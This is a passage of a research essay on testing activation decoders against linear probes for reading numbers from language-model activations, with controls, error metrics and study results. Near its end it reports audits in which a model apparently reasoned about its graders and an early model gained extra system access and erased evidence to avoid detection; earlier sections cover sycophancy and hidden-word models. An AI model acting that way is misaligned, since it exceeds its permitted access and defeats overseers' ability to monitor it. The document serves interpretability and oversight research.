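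A yes-or-no version of the test gave a misleading result. When the researchers asked whether the model had detected an injection, its accuracy reached 97.3 per cent for a strong injection at the first layer. But the same injection made "yes" more likely by almost exactly the same amount for unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Comparing two sentences avoids this problem because a general shift towards "yes" does not favour either one. An injected activation could also push a decoder towards "yes", so threshold questions need to be checked against unrelated questions too.

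*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) also found a gap between what models write and what their activations contain. Eight models did no better than chance at detecting whether their computation had been altered, although linear probes detected the change with 75.0 and 95.8 per cent accuracy in the two models tested. Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but the confidence it gave was usually lower after an alteration, with a separation of 0.647. A version of this model fine-tuned to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered cases in a test with new directions. Training can therefore teach a model to report an internal change, which is encouraging for trained decoders.

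Decoding with a second model resembles these tests in that a language model has to turn information in a vector into words, and its bias toward "yes" or certain digits can distort the result. But the decoder reads a saved activation, so questioning the decoder cannot change the state being measured. The decoder also receives only activations, whereas a model rating itself can see the whole conversation and may base its rating on the text.

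The strength comparison also had an advantage that most trained decoders lack. Hahami and colleagues added vectors of different lengths directly to the model's activations, whereas activation oracles and natural language autoencoders rescale the vectors they receive. However, oracles inject activations in early layers, which is where Llama could compare strengths.

The lack of specificity that Martorell and Bianchi found could easily affect decoders too. If a decoder rates letters of complaint for anger, the researcher should compare its ratings with the outputs of probes for anger, fear and sadness on the same activations. Ratings that follow all three equally well may measure only how emotional the letters are.

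## Showing that the answer came from the activation

A decoder's estimate can be accurate and consistent over twenty samples without being evidence of how the target model represents the quantity, because the correct number could have come from at least three sources other than the activation.

One possible source of a decoder's correct answer is nearby text, which the decoder can reconstruct from the activation (text inversion). It may recover the sentence about the hall and copy "112" from it, or recover the question about the time four hours after 13:00 and work out "17:00" itself before the target model has done so.

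The answer can also come from what the decoder learned in training. If an activation identifies Albert Einstein, the decoder can supply his birth year, 1879, even if the target model encodes a wrong year, such as 1889, or none.

The decoder may also be right by chance when it guesses a common value. In Zhao and colleagues' age test, the activation oracle answered "45" for a 44-year-old patient, which counted as correct, but it gave the same answer for a 67-year-old.

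### Benchmarks that need no activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if a researcher can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not from outside, for example by prompting. They first checked whether existing benchmarks require privileged information. The six tasks came from earlier evaluations of Patchscopes and LatentQA, and included naming a country's currency and the company that makes a product. Llama 3.1 8B, given only the text and the question, was right 64 per cent of the time on average. A LatentQA decoder built on the same model and given the activations also scored 64 per cent, and Patchscopes scored 38. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model beat both decoders. So when Patchscopes outperforms a probe at naming currencies, the reason may be what any language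 model knows about currencies.

They then tested whether text inversion could account for the scores. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations, and had an ordinary Llama model answer the questions from the reconstructions. With activations from the whole text, the average score was again 64 per cent. Inversion would therefore be enough to produce the LatentQA decoders' results, though this doesn't prove that the decoders work that way. Reconstructions from a single activation were less accurate, and answers based on them matched Patchscopes on only about half of the tasks.

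Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people to separate what the target had learned from what the decoder had learned. In the first set, each person's country, favourite food and other attributes matched what the name suggested. The second set shuffled the attributes among the people, and the third used made-up names and made-up attributes. The LatentQA decoder named the right country 72 per cent of the time on the first set, 3 per cent on the second and never on the third. On the shuffled set, its answers fitted the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned, apparently because the decoder had recovered the name and guessed from that.

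The reverse experiment is less conclusive. The decoder had learned made-up biographies that the target had not been trained on, so a faithful decoder should have had nothing to report. It averaged 27 per cent over the six attributes, compared with 24 per cent when both models had learned the biographies. But each attribute had at most ten possible values, so guessing would explain a good part of both scores. A probe on the activations of the target that had learned the biographies reached only 25 per cent, which suggests that those activations contained little information about the attributes.

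Some answers in the shuffled set were also right by chance. Patchscopes got 24 per cent of favourite sports and 27 per cent of favourite board games right, while the other methods stayed below 10 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute this to the small number of common sports and games and to the scoring rule, which accepts a right answer from any layer of the decoder. Under that rule, a decoder that guessed an hour of the day at random at each of 32 layers would be scored correct 74 per cent of the time.

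These tests covered only categories and used models of about eight billion parameters. Karvonen and colleagues' oracles later recovered some invented attributes, so decoders can sometimes report facts they hadn't already learned. For a birth year, the informative cases are those where the target and the decoder give different answers when prompted directly. If the target wrongly answers "1889" for Einstein and the decoder reports 1889 from the target's activation, the decoder is unlikely to have supplied the year itself.

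### The same words with a different state behind them

One way to control for text inversion is to keep the words at the injected positions fixed and change the text before them. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems. One version in each pair gave all the necessary information, such as a swimming pool's length and width, and the other left some out, giving only the pool's floor area. From the target model's reasoning they took 54 fragments, such as "That means we only need to", that don't reveal which version the model is working on. They gave the oracle each fragment's activations from both versions, and its classification was the same for 53 of the 54 fragments. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59 per cent of the time when the problem was complete.

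The result counts against the oracle, with two reservations. The activations at those words may not have contained the difference, which a probe could check. A strong default answer can also hide a real signal, as Bauer and colleagues found with the oracle that kept answering "No" about sycophancy. Comparing the oracle's probabilities for the two answers would have been a more sensitive test.

In a related experiment, Jakkli and colleagues edited a model's earlier reasoning to change the reason it gave for doubt, but left the words the oracle received unchanged. For example, they replaced an algebraic identity with a check of the last digit in reasoning that verified 17 × 23 = 391. The oracle's answer changed accordingly, but the phrase "units digit" appeared just before the words it had received. Across the 15 edited cases, every correct update repeated a keyword from just before those words.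 An oracle that reports a changed price may likewise have recovered the new price from a few tokens earlier.

Bauer and colleagues got a better result when they asked why a model was about to change course. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when given only the last activation. Given the last 50, it scored 2.10, higher than Qwen3-8B scored when answering the same question from the full text. This is some evidence that the oracle used information beyond the text, although a stronger reader might have got more out of the text than Qwen3-8B did.

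The clearest positive evidence comes from giving the same text to models with different weights. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) took four open models and fine-tuned three copies of each to hide the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". They read the copies' activations with NLA verbalizers trained only on the original models. All three copies received the same prompts, which contained none of the words. At positions in this shared text, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time.

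Text inversion would have recovered the same text from all three copies. The verbalizer's own knowledge could not have revealed which copy hid which word, and a word it tends to write regardless of the activation would have appeared equally often for each copy. The experiment therefore excludes all three alternative sources, at least for words. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran a similar check on their hidden-word models, counting how often the descriptions of each model mentioned words hidden by the other models. Nobody appears to have done the same with hidden numbers, where a bias toward certain answers is a known problem.

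### Near misses

A decoder may respond when a value changes but still be unable to tell that value from nearby ones. Denamganaï's near-miss test used the reconstructor of one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to compare the NLA's own description, which was treated as accurate, with altered copies. In each copy, another model had changed one claim to something the conversation did not contain. In one case, "trademark" became "copyright" and the other eight claims were unchanged.

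True accounts won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations, but only 60.2 per cent of comparisons with the one-claim rivals (95 per cent interval: 47 to 73 per cent), which is compatible with chance.

The geometry explains why. The reconstruction from an unedited description already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by only 1.6 degrees, nearly at right angles to the existing error. If we treat these angles as lengths on a flat surface, the new error is

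√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06

The error therefore grows by about 0.06 degrees, which is also the average increase that Denamganaï measured for the false rivals. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased the error by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much. If replacing "112" with "118" changes only one token in a description, it will probably affect the reconstruction about as little as the false rivals did.

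The test had some bias in the NLA's favour, because the judge was the reconstructor, which had been trained with the verbalizer and had access to the real activation. On the other hand, Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original description was true. NLAs often get details wrong, and if one false detail is replaced with another, neither description should give a better reconstruction.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited an NLA for the same model by changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2 per cent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Dingeto treats this as a lower bound, because when the activations did contain a topic, a related control detected it only 28 per cent of the time. Probes were also about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general subject. Many of the details were probably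 never in the activation, so no decoder could have read them from it.

Dingeto also describes a failure in which the reconstruction depends on a false claim. In an artificial setting where the true content was known exactly, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five standard training runs. The equivalent with numbers would be a verbalizer that writes "41" whenever the attendance is 112, and a reconstructor that has learned to read "41" as 112. The reconstruction would be good even though the text misled the reader. Scoring the text with a separately trained reconstructor exposed the codes. The share of coded claims that affected the score fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect.

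Released NLAs seem much less prone to this. Denamganaï found that when an outside model rewrote a description, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1 per cent of the way towards the one produced from another conversation's description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw only small losses when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French.

### Sufficiency and truth

Šekrst and Geld argue that such failures follow from the reconstruction test itself. A good reconstruction shows that a description is sufficient to recover the activation, but a false description can also be sufficient, because it only has to pick out the right vector.

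Suppose an NLA writes, "A hall with 112 people; the model is checking this against a safety limit." The first half may be enough to identify the activation. If the second half doesn't affect the reconstruction, the NLA would score just as well without it, or with a false statement in its place. If the second half does affect the reconstruction, the score improves when the reconstruction gets closer to the activation, whether or not the model is checking anything.

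Šekrst and Geld compare this with intervention. When a model is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, researchers can replace its internal feature for Texas with one for California, and the model then answers "Sacramento". This change was predictable from the claim that the feature stood for Texas, and if the claim had been false, the prediction would have been wrong.

Experiments with NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B support the distinction. Researchers warm-started one NLA on deliberately false summaries and another on ordinary ones. After reinforcement learning, the two had nearly the same FVE, 0.68 and 0.70. A judge model found 0.7 per cent of the first NLA's claims plausible and 7.6 per cent of the second's. The ordinary NLA had started at 21 per cent, so training improved its reconstructions while making its claims less plausible. One likely reason the FVEs were so close is that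 the false summaries still correctly quoted the last word of the text, which contributes a great deal to the reconstruction. These were small NLAs trained on only 20,000 documents. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, though only about a quarter of its claims about details were plausible.

The best reply is that edited descriptions can steer the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description from the point where Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with the related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. With Δ as the difference between the two reconstructions, they replaced the original activation h with

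h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At a sufficient strength, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half of the attempts succeeded in redirecting the rhyme. In another experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The edit contained no odd number for the model to repeat.

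Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words identify states that affect the output, but argue that this doesn't show what the states are. The "reward" state could be a belief, a memory of the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers, and the same change to the activation would affect any of these. They also offer another explanation for why deleting true claims harms the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The reconstruction may depend on how close claims are to the text's subject, with truth helping only because true claims tend to be close. This would explain why false claims related to the text mattered more than unrelated false ones.

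I think their objection is stronger for claims about what a model is doing with a number than for claims about the number itself. If a researcher edits "112" to "300" and the model then reports an attendance near 300, it matters little whether we call the state a belief. But the formula gives every edit a push of the same length, so changing "112" to "118" would push the activation as far as changing it to "300". To test whether the size of a number carries over to the model's report, the researcher should keep Δ at its original length.

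### A set of controls for quantities

The hidden-word experiment adapts well to numbers. Researchers could invent several hundred villages and fine-tune copies of a target model on articles about them, assigning the populations differently in each copy. The village of Orrowmere might have 42 inhabitants in one copy, 43 in another and 420 in a third. The test prompt names the village but doesn't give its population. The decoder, which has never seen the articles, has to report that number. A probe fitted to other villages shows whether the activation contains the population. Five controls then help locate the source of a right answer.

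The first run measures what the decoder answers without the activation being studied. The researcher asks the usual question but leaves the placeholder's own vector in place or injects the average activation over many texts. (A vector of zeros won't work with decoders that divide by the vector's length.) The decoder can still give a lot of information. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about politically censored topics, their oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them.

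Next, the researcher injects the activation from another village and scores the answer against both populations. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) includes an example of such a swap. It decodes DeepSeek V3's activations at meaningless filler dots into lists of 50 tokens, and a judge model tries to pick the answer from each list. The judge was right 74.6 per cent of the time with the correct list and 0.6 per cent with a list from another example, so it was evidently relying on the lists.

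The text-only guess comes from a language model that receives the prompt and the same question but not the activation. This model should have the same general knowledge as the decoder, so the decoder's base model is a natural choice. The control is decisive for numbers that the text states or implies. Denamganaï points out that giving activations to a monitor that already has the transcript can improve its performance only on claims that the transcript doesn't settle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their main evaluations.

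The fourth control gives the same prompt to the three fine-tuned copies, so the hidden value changes but the words stay the same. Where fine-tuning is too expensive, a researcher can instead change a number much earlier in the text and inject only activations from later words that are identical in each version. This test is weaker because those activations may still encode the number's digits.

Finally, the near-miss test compares the true population with wrong values that the researcher chooses. For an oracle, the researcher compares the adjusted score of "42" with those of "43" and "420", so that a general preference for one numeral cancels out. For an NLA, the researcher writes descriptions that differ only in the number and scores them with both the NLA's own reconstructor and an independent one.

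| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| The decoder is as accurate with no activation | Its own knowledge or a common value explains the score |
| With a swapped activation, the answer follows the other village | The decoder is using the activation, possibly only to recover the village's name |
| With a swapped activation, the answer stays the same | The decoder is ignoring the difference between the activations |
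| The text-only guess is as accurate as the decoder | The result is no evidence of privileged information, even if the decoder did use the activation |
| The answer changes with the hidden value while all the text stays the same | The decoder is getting information about the value from the activation |
| The answer does not change with the hidden value | The decoder failed if a probe can read the value; otherwise the activation may not contain it |
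| "42" beats "420" but not "43" | The decoder can read the rough size |
| "42" beats "43" but not "420" | The decoder can read leading digits but not how many digits there are |
| "42" beats both | The decoder can read the value at this precision, as a magnitude or as a string of digits |

The second-to-last result is more likely than it may seem, because when a decoder writes one digit per token, "42" and "420" are the same until the third step, where it either stops or writes a zero.

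Near-miss tests also need many examples. If a decoder's true success rate is 60 per cent, a researcher needs about 200 independent pairs for an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing it from guessing. The pairs should cover many villages, since 200 pairs involving Orrowmere would mostly measure how well the decoder reads one activation.

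## Comparing the decoder's estimate with the probe's

A decoder can pass the controls that test where its answer came from and still be less accurate than a linear probe that takes minutes to fit. To compare them, a researcher runs both on the same activations and measures their errors on the same scale.

### Setting up the comparison

Both methods should receive activations from the same layer and tokens. The test values should not be used to fit the probe or choose the decoder's settings.

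A comparison can easily favour one method by accident if the two methods read different layers. Bauer and colleagues' oracle for Qwen3-8B got its best single-layer results with activations from layer 22, about 62 per cent of the way through the network, and did better still with five neighbouring layers at once. A probe restricted to layer 18 would be at a disadvantage against that oracle. The best layer also depends on the quantity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), probes could read the first step in a number sequence only after about layer 7, while the sequence's final number, at a later token, became harder to read after layer 8. A researcher can fix one layer for both methods in advance, or let each method use its own best layer, chosen on values that are not used in the comparison.

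The probe has an advantage of its own, because its training examples reveal the range and the unit. If all the halls in the data held between 50 and 500 people, the probe will rarely guess 5,000, but the decoder has no such information. One remedy is to use the probe's training examples to fit a simple correction to the decoder's answers:

log₂ x ≈ a + b · log₂ d

Here x is the true value and d is the decoder's answer. The uncorrected error is the error a reader would make by relying on the decoder's text, and the corrected error better measures how much information the text contains. Both are worth reporting.

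The comparison also needs two baselines: a constant guess, such as the median of the training values, and the text-only guess from the controls.

The text-only guess can completely change how good a decoder's score looks. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, an activation oracle had an average AUC of 0.796 on five yes-or-no monitoring tasks. (AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) A more capable model that read only the transcript scored 0.828.

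The choice of reader for this baseline depends on the question. In the tests by Bazzani and Mossing, Qwen3-8B did better with the descriptions than with the text, but Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone. The weaker reader can be used to test whether a decoder reveals something the target model cannot report. An auditor who already has the text should compare the decoder with the strongest reader available.

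*RepProbe* (2026) applies much of this design to a graded quantity, but compares the probe with the model's own answer rather than a decoder's. Video language models counted the repetitions of an action in clips, from 1 to 20. The probe, trained on 1,000 clips, read the same final activation that produced the model's answer. On synthetic clips with few repetitions, the probes for two models were within one of the true count 92.3 and 93.9 per cent of the time. The models' answers were that close 53.8 and 58.4 per cent of the time, and they clustered on a few numbers.

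As a control, the researchers trained a probe on shuffled labels, and its average error was 6.57, about the same as random guessing. If the counts were evenly spread, always answering "10" would give an average error of only 5. Beating the shuffled probe is therefore easier than beating the best constant answer.

### Measuring the error

For positive quantities, most of the useful measures start from the log error of each answer:

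eᵢ = |log₂(dᵢ / xᵢ)|

An error of 1 means that the answer is double or half the true value.

| Measure | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log error | Average of eᵢ | Whether a few huge errors or many small ones caused it |
| Median relative error | 2^m − 1, where m is the median of eᵢ | The worst half of the answers |
| Share within a tolerance | Share of answers with eᵢ below a limit, such as 1 for a factor of two | How wrong the other answers are, and whether a constant would do as well |
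| Rank correlation | Correlation between the ranks of the answers and the ranks of the true values | A wrong unit or scale |
| Mean angular error | Average distance the short way round the circle | Whether the test values covered the whole circle |

The tolerance has to be fixed before anyone sees the answers, and it should suit the use. A factor of two is generous for a train fare but reasonable for the size of a crowd. Logarithms are undefined for zero and negative numbers, so quantities that can take those values need the absolute error divided by the spread of the true values.

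Missing answers can distort all of these measures. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues raised an oracle's accuracy from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent by keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, but this left only 19.4 per cent of the cases. A fair comparison would use a probe that also discards its least certain estimates until it covers the same share of cases as the decoder.

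Ferrara suggests dividing a model's success at reporting something by the probe's success at detecting it. With E as the mean log error, a version for quantities is

ratio = (E of the constant − E of the decoder) / (E of the constant − E of the probe)

If the errors are 1.5 for the constant, 0.9 for the decoder and 0.3 for the probe, the ratio is 0.5, so the decoder achieves half the probe's improvement over the constant. The ratio can exceed 1 because the probe gives only a lower limit on what the activation contains. When the probe barely beats the constant, the denominator is close to zero, so the ratio is meaningless.

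### A decoder that always answers "10"

Suppose a test uses ten true values: 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 17 and 19. One decoder answers "10" every time. Another answers with three times the true value. A rough probe returns 7, 6, 9, 8, 12, 10, 15, 13, 20 and 16.

| Method | Within a factor of two | Median relative error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "10" | 100% | 36% | None |
| Three times the true value | 0% | 200% | 1.00 |
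| Rough probe | 100% | 17% | 0.94 |

The constant decoder gets a perfect tolerance score because every test value lies between 5 and 20, even though its answers contain no information about the values. The rank correlation of a constant is undefined, and some software returns an error, so it is safest to report that the answers did not vary. The decoder that triples everything fails the tolerance test completely, but the fitted correction divides its answers by three, which makes them perfect.

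A decoder that always gives the same answer scores lower when the true values cover a wider range. If they were spread evenly on a log scale from 10 to 100,000, always answering "10" would be within a factor of two only 7.5 per cent of the time. The best constant answer, 1,000, would succeed 15 per cent of the time, so a decoder that scored 20 per cent would be only slightly better than a constant.

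The same problem occurs with times of day. If a test uses only the whole hours from 9:00 to 17:00, a decoder that always answers "noon" has an average error of 2.3 hours, well below the six hours expected from random guessing around the 24-hour clock. Rank correlation doesn't suit hours because a circle has no lowest value, so the decoder's error must be compared with the error from a constant guess.

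### Testing what the decoder adds

A good score may reflect information that the text-only guess already contains. To check, the researcher can regress the decoder's answers on both of the other estimates:

log₂ dᵢ = a + b · pᵢ + c · tᵢ + error

Here pᵢ is the probe's estimate for the i-th activation and tᵢ is the text-only guess, both in log₂ units. The coefficient b measures how much the decoder's answer changes with the probe's estimate when the text-only guess stays the same, and c measures how much it changes with the text-only guess when the probe's estimate stays the same. If b is 0.8 and c is 0.1, doubling the probe's estimate multiplies the decoder's answer by about 1.74, and doubling the text-only guess multiplies it by about 1.07. A decoder that guesses from the text would have a b near zero and a large c. Both coefficients are zero for the decoder that always answers "10".

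This regression describes what the decoder follows. To find out whether its answer adds anything, the researcher predicts the true value instead:

log₂ xᵢ = a′ + b′ · pᵢ + c′ · tᵢ + g · log₂ dᵢ + error

The researcher fits this equation with and without the last term and compares the two versions on held-out values. If the decoder's term reduces the error, the decoder's estimate contains information that the other two estimates lack.

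Two noisy readings of one quantity are better together than either alone, so g can be positive even if the decoder reads exactly the same information as the probe. In the first equation, noise in the probe's estimates makes b too small, and if those estimates resemble the text-only guesses, some of the probe's influence is counted in c.

The choice of texts matters more than the statistics. If every sentence states the attendance, the probe and the text-only guess will both be nearly perfect, and no regression can separate them. The invented villages with hidden populations work much better, because the text contains no information about the true figure. Several activations from one village are not independent, so the researcher should calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole villages.

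### Published comparisons with probes

In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev trained a decoder to describe single activations from the middle of Qwen3-8B, and an encoder to rebuild each activation from its description. The method closely resembles a natural language autoencoder. For each of six yes-or-no questions, GPT-5 answered from the descriptions, and a linear probe predicted the answer from the activations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first with the last token's activation and then with an average over all tokens.

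| Question | Probe, last token | Decoder, last token | Probe, average | Decoder, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5 | 72.5 | 87.0 | 79.5 |
| Gender of a person in a biography | 81.0 | 61.3 | 96.2 | 70.8 |
| Is the news about sport? | 94.2 | 91.5 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| Is the sentence in the past tense? | 97.5 | 94.5 | 98.5 | 91.2 |
| Singular or plural | 96.2 | 88.5 | 96.7 | 63.4 |
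| Language of the text | 99.5 | 50.7 | 99.2 | 54.8 |

The probe outperformed the decoder in every comparison. The gap was smallest for the topic of sport and largest for language, probably because the decoder had trained only on English. A version trained on several languages reached 78.5 and 85.5 per cent on the language question, still well below the probe.

The same descriptions did well on a retrieval test. Chalnev generated a description for each of 1,000 activations, encoded it, and found that the nearest original activation was the right one 95.7 per cent of the time. A description can therefore identify one activation among a thousand and still not be enough to answer a simple question about it. The topic and a few local phrases may be enough to tell unrelated texts apart. Chalnev treats the result mainly as confirmation that the training loop works.

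Chalnev also ran a small test on numbers. The model received arithmetic problems such as "4 * 7 = ", 50 at each level of difficulty, and the decoder described the activation at the final space. The exact answer appeared for 46 per cent of the problems with one-digit answers and none of those with two- or three-digit answers. The decoder mostly wrote 5, 10, 12 or 15 regardless of the problem. For problems with two-digit answers, the first digit of the answer appeared in 52 per cent of the descriptions. This measure is lenient, because a decoder that keeps writing "10" and "12" succeeds whenever the answer begins with 1.

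A linear probe at the same position got the first digit of the two-digit answers right every time. This would suggest that the decoder was at fault if the probe was tested on new problems, but Chalnev does not say whether it was. The probe may have memorised a short list of sums. The result also covers only the first digit, so it doesn't establish that the activation held the whole answer.

In the sycophancy test by Jakkli and colleagues, the target model, Qwen3 32B, changed its answer to suit the user in half of the cases, while its reasoning never mentioned the user's preference. The oracle distinguished these cases from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.60 when given activations from the whole reply. A probe on the same activations scored 0.77, but this figure is probably too high because the researchers scored the probe on its own training data.

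The test also used only ten prompts of each kind. If each prompt supplied one case, the standard error of the oracle's AUC was about 0.13, so its AUC of 0.60 is compatible with both chance and the probe's score. The result is therefore weak evidence for ranking either method above the other.

Dingeto compared a verbalizer with a probe at identifying which words had occurred in the preceding 64 tokens. The target was Pythia-160M, a small model that Dingeto had trained further to keep a list of common words readable from its activations. Between 44 and 63 per cent of the words the verbalizer named had occurred, depending on the reconstructor and the training run. When Dingeto set the probe to find the same share of the words present as the verbalizer did, about 80 per cent of the probe's choices were correct.

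A further experiment showed that the information reached the verbalizer but was lost in the writing. After Dingeto redesigned how activations entered the verbalizer, a probe could read the words from the verbalizer's state just before it began to write, with a score of about 0.80. The words the verbalizer then wrote were right only 56 to 63 per cent of the time. Neither a larger verbalizer nor a direct reward for true statements closed the gap.

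Bauer and colleagues came closest to giving an oracle the probe's advantages by training oracles narrowly. These oracles matched linear probes but never significantly outperformed them. They also trained a model on the same objective as the oracle, but gave it the preceding text instead of the activations. This model performed about as well as the oracle, though they consider the result too uncertain to be strong evidence.

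Apart from Chalnev's sums, all of these comparisons concern categories or words. None includes a decoder's relative error, rank correlation or angular error alongside a probe's. The comparisons suggest that a probe would outperform a decoder on quantities too, but the size of the gap is unknown.

### When the two disagree

If the probe is right and the decoder is wrong, fitting a second probe to the decoder's own activations, as Dingeto did, shows whether the value was lost as it entered the decoder or when the decoder produced its answer.

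*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* describes experiments with oracles and models that hide a secret word. On models trained to give hints, an oracle trained only on the original model named the word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35 per cent for those trained on a model with the same secret. The word remained readable inside these oracles, but training had taught them not to output it. A similar problem could arise with quantities if every training example came from a model in the same state, such as one whose price estimate was always €40, so it is sensible to vary the quantity during training.

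When the decoder and the probe are both wrong, the activation may still contain the value. Ferrara argues that a model's failure to report something can't be interpreted if the probe finds nothing either. The probe may also have failed for a trivial reason, such as a change in the text's format. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), probes applied without retraining to new text with numbered sentences were right 20.6 to 28.9 per cent of the time. Removing the numbering from the same text reduced this to 11.1 to 12.2 per cent. The researcher should therefore retrain the probe on the new format before concluding that the value is absent.

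Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a natural language autoencoder may omit information because the activation doesn't contain it, because training doesn't reward mentioning it, or because the verbalizer hasn't yet learned to mention it. More training can partly distinguish these explanations. Scores for secret words kept rising for most of training, which suggests that the verbalizer was still learning, while the score for an author's age stayed flat.

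The result is most exciting, and easiest to misinterpret, when the decoder is right and the probe fails. As with Gemma's answers to easy mathematics problems, the decoder may have read a form of the value that a linear probe misses, or it may have worked out the answer from the text. The text-only guess should come first because it is easy to run, followed by a more flexible probe. If the text-only guess fails and the flexible probe succeeds, the decoder probably read the activation.

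Even if both estimates are right, the probe and the decoder may be using different information. The probe may respond to magnitude while the decoder copies a string of digits. In that case, writing some of the numbers as words or in scientific notation would affect the two differently. If the probe and the decoder overestimate the same halls, even among halls of equal size, they are probably reading a common signal, unless the text-only guess is also too high for those halls.

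A probe can also be right for an irrelevant reason. In the secret-word study, probes identified the hidden word almost perfectly, even from activations on unrelated topics. The researchers warn that examples from the same fine-tuned models appeared in both training and test data, so the probes may have recognised the model rather than the word. In the village experiment, a probe trained on all the fine-tuned copies could likewise learn to recognise the copy in which Orrowmere has 420 inhabitants. Testing the probe on a new copy would keep this from inflating its accuracy.

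### Checking that the model uses the value

Agreement between the probe and the decoder does not show that the target model uses the quantity. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes could read the carries in an addition, but does not conclude that the model relies on the directions those probes read. When Dingeto altered the activation, the words that training had made easy to read had almost no effect on the model's behaviour. A decoder could therefore report such content correctly even though the model barely used it.

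The most direct check is to replace part of one run's activations with those from another and see how the target model's answer changes. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) did this for arithmetic problems that a model could solve in one format but not in another, such as words or computer code. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer from a matched successful run corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85 per cent of the failed multiplications. Copying those of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

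For the villages, the researcher can take the activation from the copy of the model in which Orrowmere has 420 inhabitants and insert it into the copy in which the village has 42. The researcher can then compare the target model's answer, the probe's estimate and the decoder's answer.

| Target model's answer | Probe | Decoder | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to 420 | 420 | 420 | The decoder reports a value that the model can use at this point |
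| Moves to 420 | 420 | 42 or no number | The decoder misses a value that affects the answer |
| Stays at 42 | 420 | 420 | The activation contains the value, but the model does not take its answer from there |
| Moves to 420 | Wrong | 420 | The probe has the wrong form, or the decoder recognised something that goes with the value |

Swapping activations between copies is better than pushing an activation along the probe's direction, because the push changes the probe's estimate by construction. The swap does, however, also change everything else that differs between the two activations. A useful control is to swap in the same copy's activation for another village with 420 inhabitants. If the model then outputs 420, the activation encodes a population and not just the name Orrowmere.

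### When a decoder is still worth running

Chalnev advises training a probe if the question is known in advance, which leaves decoders for quantities nobody thought to ask about. Bauer and colleagues similarly recommend oracles for complex, open-ended questions, such as why a model abandoned a line of reasoning.

Bazzani and Mossing describe the best examples, which come from audits of Anthropic's models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used natural language autoencoders to find cases in which the model appeared to reason about how someone would grade its work, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained extra access to a system and then removed the evidence. The descriptions of its activations presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. Neither case concerned a quantity,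 but the same approach could reveal that a model approving invoices is tracking the number of days since the last payment, even if nobody had thought to measure that.

Reading every token of a long transcript this way takes a lot of compute. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the compute needed by averaging the activations over a window of tokens and describing the average. Wider windows made it easier to find signs that a model had invented a result, as long as the window stayed within the invented passage, because those signs were present at every token there. Secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of the reply, became harder to find. A quantity that a model represents for only one or two tokens, such as a subtotal, would probably be lost in the average too.

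A probe can check a quantity suggested by a decoder. Dingeto used probes to check a verbalizer's statements about words. On a model with extra training for readability, the probe scored a true statement higher than a false one 96.5 per cent of the time, compared with 82.3 per cent on an ordinary version. The check therefore works best for content that is already easy to read. For other content, a low probe score is weaker evidence against the decoder.

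For the invoices, the researcher would collect texts with known payment dates, fit a probe for the number of days, and apply the error measures and the swap test to both the probe and the decoder. If the decoder suggests twenty quantities and the researcher fits a probe for each, one or two may look readable by chance, so the final test needs texts that were not used in the search.
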